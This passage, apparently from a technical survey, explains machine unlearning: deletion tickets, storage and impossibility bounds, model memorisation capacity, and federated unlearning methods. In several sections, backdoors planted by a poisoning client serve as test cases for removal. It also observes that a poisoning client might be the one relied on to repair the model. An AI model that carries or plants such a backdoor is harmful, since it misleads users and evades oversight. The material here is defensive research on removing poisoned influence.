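Suppose eight users each contribute one example to a learner that uses the smallest positive example as its threshold. User 5's ticket contains the smallest positive example among users 1 to 4, the smallest among users 7 and 8, and user 6's example if it is positive. If user 5 leaves, the smallest of these is the new threshold. If several users leave, their tickets together contain the summaries needed for the users who remain. With 1,000 users and a million possible points, a ticket needs about ten summaries of 20 bits each.

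The tickets total about 200,000 bits, ten times as much as the examples, but no party has to store more than a few hundred bits. Ghazi and colleagues consider only one round of deletions. After user 5 leaves, other tickets may still contain summaries that include user 5's example.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues extend tickets to the task of checking whether any classifier fits the data. For thresholds, the developer needs to store only one bit centrally. But they prove that for some other classes, either the central storage or the tickets must be almost as large as the dataset.

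They also show that a limit on the number of deletions can reduce storage. Suppose a classifier has a straight boundary and d features, and no boundary separates the data. If people can delete only one example, the developer stores just the examples whose removal would make separation possible. There are at most d + 2 of these, or 102 with 100 features. For k deletions, the number of combinations to store can grow to about (d + 2)^k. Some growth is unavoidable. With 100 features and five deletions, the worst dataset requires about 75 million bits.

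### How far do these limits reach?

The impossibility theorem rules out guarantees that hold for every dataset and every request, but many requests are easy. In the opening example, deleting any point other than 10 leaves the threshold at 10, so a forget-only procedure can handle that request correctly by leaving the model unchanged.

Even without knowing the exact answer, a developer may be able to guess a good one. With 1,000 positive examples spread evenly over a million points, the next positive example is usually about 1,000 above the smallest. Raising the threshold by 1,000 would typically misclassify around 0.1% of the points. Under the memorisation bound, this is still a complete failure, because all wrong thresholds are equally bad. This helps explain why practical source-free methods can preserve accuracy without a certificate. Gradient ascent on the forget set alone is also forget-only,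 so no step size can make it match retraining on every dataset.

The retraining standard may be stricter than some applications need. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) argue that it protects against an unrealistically strong attacker, who can recover all the retained data as well as the unlearned model. They propose a definition based on a more realistic attacker. This could allow methods that the theorem rules out, but the guarantee would be weaker than matching a retrained model.

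Nobody has yet calculated the memorisation bound for a modern deep network, partly because training is random. The bound's allowance for errors includes the probability that two retraining runs produce different models. Two runs of a deep network with fresh random choices almost never produce identical weights, so the allowance cancels the whole bound. Fixing every random choice would remove this difficulty, but a developer would still need to find many datasets that produce the same network before a deletion and different networks after it.

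The storage bound is easier to apply to deep networks, but it requires little storage. Classifiers with straight boundaries have an unlimited eluder dimension when there are enough possible points, and so does any network that can reproduce those boundaries. Checking whether some setting of such a network's weights fits the remaining data can therefore require storage proportional to the number of examples. For 50,000 images, one bit each would take about 6 kilobytes, far less than the network itself.

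### Can a network's existing memory be used for deletion?

Large networks already store a great deal about their training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much better each model could compress its training data. The total saving stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits for transformers trained on random labels. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, a network with 1,300 parameters could hold the 1,000 bits from the threshold example.

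A large language model still can't hold its whole training set. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 2,000 of the text's size. Compressing the text would not close a gap that large. They also found that once a model's capacity is full, it memorises less about individual examples as it learns more general patterns.

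A network with enough capacity may still not store the right information. Radić and colleagues give lower bounds on the amount, but their bounds do not specify which facts about the retained data a network should keep or how a procedure could read them. A network might memorise thousands of passages word for word and still lack the information needed to work out how retraining would have changed its weights. Radić and colleagues leave open whether what large networks memorise can support certified forget-only unlearning.

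Training a network to store more for this purpose would also create a privacy risk. In the threshold example, a published model that contained the 101 smallest positive examples would reveal 101 people's values, while the ordinary model reveals one. The developer could keep the list private and publish only the threshold, but would then rely on stored data again.

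## What changes when the training data are spread over many parties?

When many parties each hold part of the training data, no party has both the forget set and all the retained data. Most of the methods described so far then need several parties to cooperate, and some stop working.

The usual way to train on such data is federated learning. A server sends the current model to clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few steps and sends back the new weights. The server averages these weights, usually counting clients with more examples more heavily, and starts the next round from the average. The data never leave the clients' machines.

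### Which earlier methods stop working?

The server doesn't have the individual records, so it cannot shard them. It can at most divide whole clients into groups and retrain only the affected group. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (Quan, Wu and Montana, 2026) describes FedCIO as working roughly this way. The clients in the affected group still have to train again.

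For a Newton update, each client could compute its own part of the Hessian and send it to the server. But for a network with 1.66 million parameters, each part would take up 11 terabytes, compared with less than 7 megabytes for the weights. Fine-tuning on the retained data is still possible, but only through more rounds of federated training.

*SoK: Challenges and Opportunities in Federated Unlearning* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) compares what each party can use. The server has every client's updates but no data. The departing client has its own data and the shared model, but not the other clients' updates. The remaining clients have neither the forget set nor each other's updates. The departing client can't unlearn effectively alone, because averaging dilutes its changes. With 100 equally weighted clients, its new weights count for 1% of the next model.

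Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022) note in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation* that client devices with little storage may delete their data after training, which makes even full retraining impossible.

### How one client's influence reaches the others

Suppose client A holds the point (3,7) and client B holds (1,2). As in the earlier regression, the model is y = wx, and each client takes one gradient step of size 0.1 per round.

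| | A's model | B's model | Average | B training without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.2 |
| Round 2 | 2.215 | 1.235 | 1.725 | 0.38 |

B never receives A's data, but A still affects B's second update. B moves w by 0.085 in that round because it starts from the average of 1.15. Without A, it would have started from 0.2 and moved w by 0.18. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, call this "forward coupling". Subtracting a gradient step in ordinary training has the same problem, but here only B can compute the correct replacement.

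### Replaying the saved updates

In FedEraser, a method by Liu and colleagues, the server saves every client's updates at regular intervals, such as every second round. When a client leaves, the server goes through the saved rounds in order. In each one, the remaining clients briefly train the corrected model to produce new updates. The server keeps the direction of each new update but gives it the length of the old one.

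If the server saves every second round and the clients do half their usual training, the work falls by a factor of four. In tests with 20 clients and small networks, FedEraser was 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast as retraining. On CIFAR-10, its test accuracy was 56.2%, about half a point below retraining. Adding up the old updates without correcting their direction gave 40.8%.

But the lengths of the saved updates still depend on the departing client. In the example, FedEraser would add B's saved updates of 0.2 and 0.085 and reach 0.285, while retraining gives 0.38. The new direction can't correct this, because B moves w upwards in both cases.

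The saved updates also take up a lot of space, as in amnesiac unlearning, and here the server needs them from every client. An update can also reveal information about a client's data. Because of this privacy risk, practical systems keep updates only briefly, according to another paper titled *Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022).

FedRecover, a later method, reduces the clients' work but still needs the training history. The server uses saved gradients and models to estimate most of the clients' new updates, as *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) explains.

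### Subtracting updates and repairing the model

Wu and colleagues wanted a method that needs no help from clients. The server subtracts the departing client's share of all past updates from the model. It then repairs the damage by distillation, training the altered model to match the original model's outputs on unlabelled data that the server supplies.

In the example, subtracting half of A's updates of 2.1 and 1.065 leaves w at 0.1425. Wu and colleagues aim for the model that would have resulted if A had taken part but always sent an update of zero, which here has w at 0.195. Distillation is supposed to close the gap between these two values. The target still differs from the 0.38 that B would reach without A, because averaging with zeros halves B's updates.

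The choice of teacher is a more serious problem, because the teacher is the original model, which learned from the data being removed. Wu and colleagues tested their method with backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. They argue that distillation won't pass on a backdoor, because the server's data do not contain the pattern. Their argument is reasonable for backdoors but not for ordinary knowledge. If a hospital's scans taught the original model to recognise a rare disease, and the server's data include similar scans, the teacher's predictions could pass that ability on.

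### Hessian methods

Liu, Xu and colleagues proposed a Newton-type method in 2022 for clients that want to delete some of their records. *Blockchain-enabled Trustworthy Federated Unlearning* (2024) explains that the method uses a diagonal Fisher matrix instead of the full Hessian. Halimi and colleagues point out that the method's guarantees hold only for convex losses and that each client still has to approximate an inverse Hessian.

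Later certificates are also limited to convex losses. *Forgetting Any Data at Any Time* (2025) covers vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different features of the same people, and assumes a convex loss. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) uses Newton-style updates without a central server and leaves non-convex losses to future work.

### Letting the departing client undo its own training

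Halimi and colleagues avoid both the stored history and the Hessian. They consider a setting where the clients are a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and one client wants to remove all its data. That client first performs gradient ascent on its own data. To prevent the model from collapsing, the client keeps it within a fixed distance of the average of the other clients' latest models.

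The client can calculate this average without seeing the individual models. With N equal clients, it is

w_ref = (N · w_global − w_own) / (N − 1),

where w_global is the final shared model and w_own is the client's last contribution to it. The client starts at w_ref and takes ascent steps. Whenever a step goes too far, the client moves the model back to the nearest point within the limit, which is a third of the average distance from w_ref to a random model. It then sends the result to the server, and the remaining clients train from there for a few rounds.

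The reference model still reflects some of the departing client's influence. In the two-client example, A would calculate 2 × 1.725 − 2.215 = 1.235, which is B's last model. This is closer to the original 1.725 than to the 0.38 that B would have reached alone. The ascent and the later training have to remove the remaining influence.

Halimi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and CIFAR-10, using a network with 1,663,370 parameters. The main test had five clients, and the departing one had added a backdoor pattern to 66% of its images. On MNIST, after one round of further training, the model classified 95.3% of normal images correctly and the backdoor worked 11.4% of the time. Retraining needed more than five rounds to do as well.

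They report that the method needs 5 to 24 times less communication than retraining, but the savings on MNIST were smaller. To reach 98.13% accuracy there, the clients sent 167 megabytes, 2.7 times less than the 453 needed for retraining. Judging from the size of the network, that is about 6 rounds for the four remaining clients instead of 17. When the departing client had mirrored its images instead of adding a backdoor, the factor was 1.8.

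Halimi's method has no certificate, so the evidence for it comes from the backdoor and mirrored-image tests and from membership inference attacks, which did about as well against the unlearned model as against a retrained one. Halimi's tests don't include the simplest alternative, in which the remaining clients just continue training the original model. In one experiment in *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025), this alone reduced a backdoor's success rate to about 10% on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10, roughly the level of guessing. In another, the success rate was still 18% and 25–30%. Some of the forgetting in Halimi's tests may therefore come from the later training and not from the ascent.

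### Has the need for data gone?

With Halimi's method, no single party needs to hold all the data. But the departing client must keep its data until unlearning is finished, and the other clients must return with theirs for the final rounds.

| Method | Saved during training | Who has to help | Data needed at deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEraser | All clients' updates, at intervals | Remaining clients | Retained data |
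| Wu and colleagues | All clients' updates, since anyone may leave | Nobody but the server | Unlabelled surrogate data |
| Halimi and colleagues | The client's own last model | Departing client, then the others | Forget set, then retained data |

This is a reasonable demand on a hospital that leaves on good terms, but less so on a lost phone or a client that has already deleted its records. If the client poisoned the model deliberately, the method relies on the attacker to carry out the repair and supply the model from which everyone else continues.

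*FedQUIT* (2024) describes a method whose unlearning step takes one round and needs neither saved updates nor public data. Again, though, the departing client must run that step on its own data.

### Exact unlearning for a model's last layer

The most complete exact result uses the old method of stored sums. Quan and colleagues keep a large pretrained network fixed and train only a final linear layer by ridge regression. The server stores the two sums that determine this layer, computed from the network's features instead of the raw data. To delete a record, the client sends the record's contribution to each sum, and the server updates the layer. Deletion takes one round and involves no other client.

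For images, the fixed network was DINOv2 ViT-B/14, which has about 86 million parameters and produces 768 features. The trained layer had only 7,680 weights for CIFAR-10, with 98.0% test accuracy, and 76,800 for CIFAR-100, with 86.4%. The weights matched to about one part in a billion those from retraining on all the data in one place, and rounding caused the remaining difference.

Like the earlier methods that keep a pretrained network fixed, this one cannot unlearn pretraining data. To remove a record, the client must still have it or its saved features. A server that kept each client's sums separately could remove a whole client without that client's help, but the sums can reveal information about the data.

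Quan and colleagues compared their method with FATS, which Tao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning* (2024). FATS uses only some of the clients and records in each round, so a deleted record may never have affected the model. FATS often avoided retraining when someone deleted a single record, but almost never when each request covered 20% of the data.

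### Exact unlearning for language models

Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization*, apply exact unlearning to the fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Their method makes the history small enough to store. Clients do not compute a full gradient. They measure the loss at two points on either side of the current weights, along a random direction z:

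g = [ℓ(w + μz) − ℓ(w − μz)] / 2μ.

The client then moves the weights along z by an amount proportional to g. A computer can regenerate z from a short seed, so the client sends only numbers like g. All the clients share 4,096 seeds, and one number per seed describes the total change to the model. At four bytes each, these numbers take about 16 kilobytes, compared with 6 gigabytes for a full update to the larger model at two bytes per parameter.

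To delete a record, the clients return to the first step that used it and replay the rest on the retained data. A second version adds noise to every update. Because of the noise, an old update could also have occurred without the record, so the procedure keeps it with a probability chosen to make the final distribution exactly match that of retraining. Ullah and Arora used a similar idea for centralised training. On TOFU with the 3-billion-parameter model, the first version took 22.5% less time than retraining and the second took 56.1% less.

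The first version saves little computation when a request arrives after training. The TOFU runs had 30 rounds, each with 10 of the 100 clients, so a client had a 4% chance of never taking part. Clients with datasets this small probably use nearly all their records whenever they take part, in which case deleting one record means replaying about 71% of the run on average.

The models also learned much less than they would have with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached only about 20% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. On TOFU, the larger Llama model's answers had an overlap score of at most 49% with the correct ones. The guarantee again covers only the fine-tuning data.

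### A certificate without a server

Lamri and Maniatakos remove the server as well. The model passes at random from one client to another, and each trains it briefly. After a deletion request, the model keeps moving. The client with the forget set takes corrective steps with added noise whenever it receives the model, and the others train as usual.

With ten clients and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 at 88–89% accuracy, about the same as retraining. At the same ε, the centralised method of Koloskova and colleagues had trained only about 20,000 weights. The new certificate is narrower because it covers only what each of the other clients observes as the model moves between clients, not everything an outsider might learn from the finished model.

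It may not cover even that. As in Koloskova's method, the noise has to hide the distance between the original model and one trained without the forget set. But Lamri and Maniatakos's noise formula, which depends on gradient size and the numbers of visits and clients, has no term for this distance. They also chose the limit on gradient size by trying several values, and the guarantee fails if a real gradient exceeds that limit. The accuracy is therefore good evidence that the method is practical, but not that it produces a certified ResNet-18 at ε = 1.
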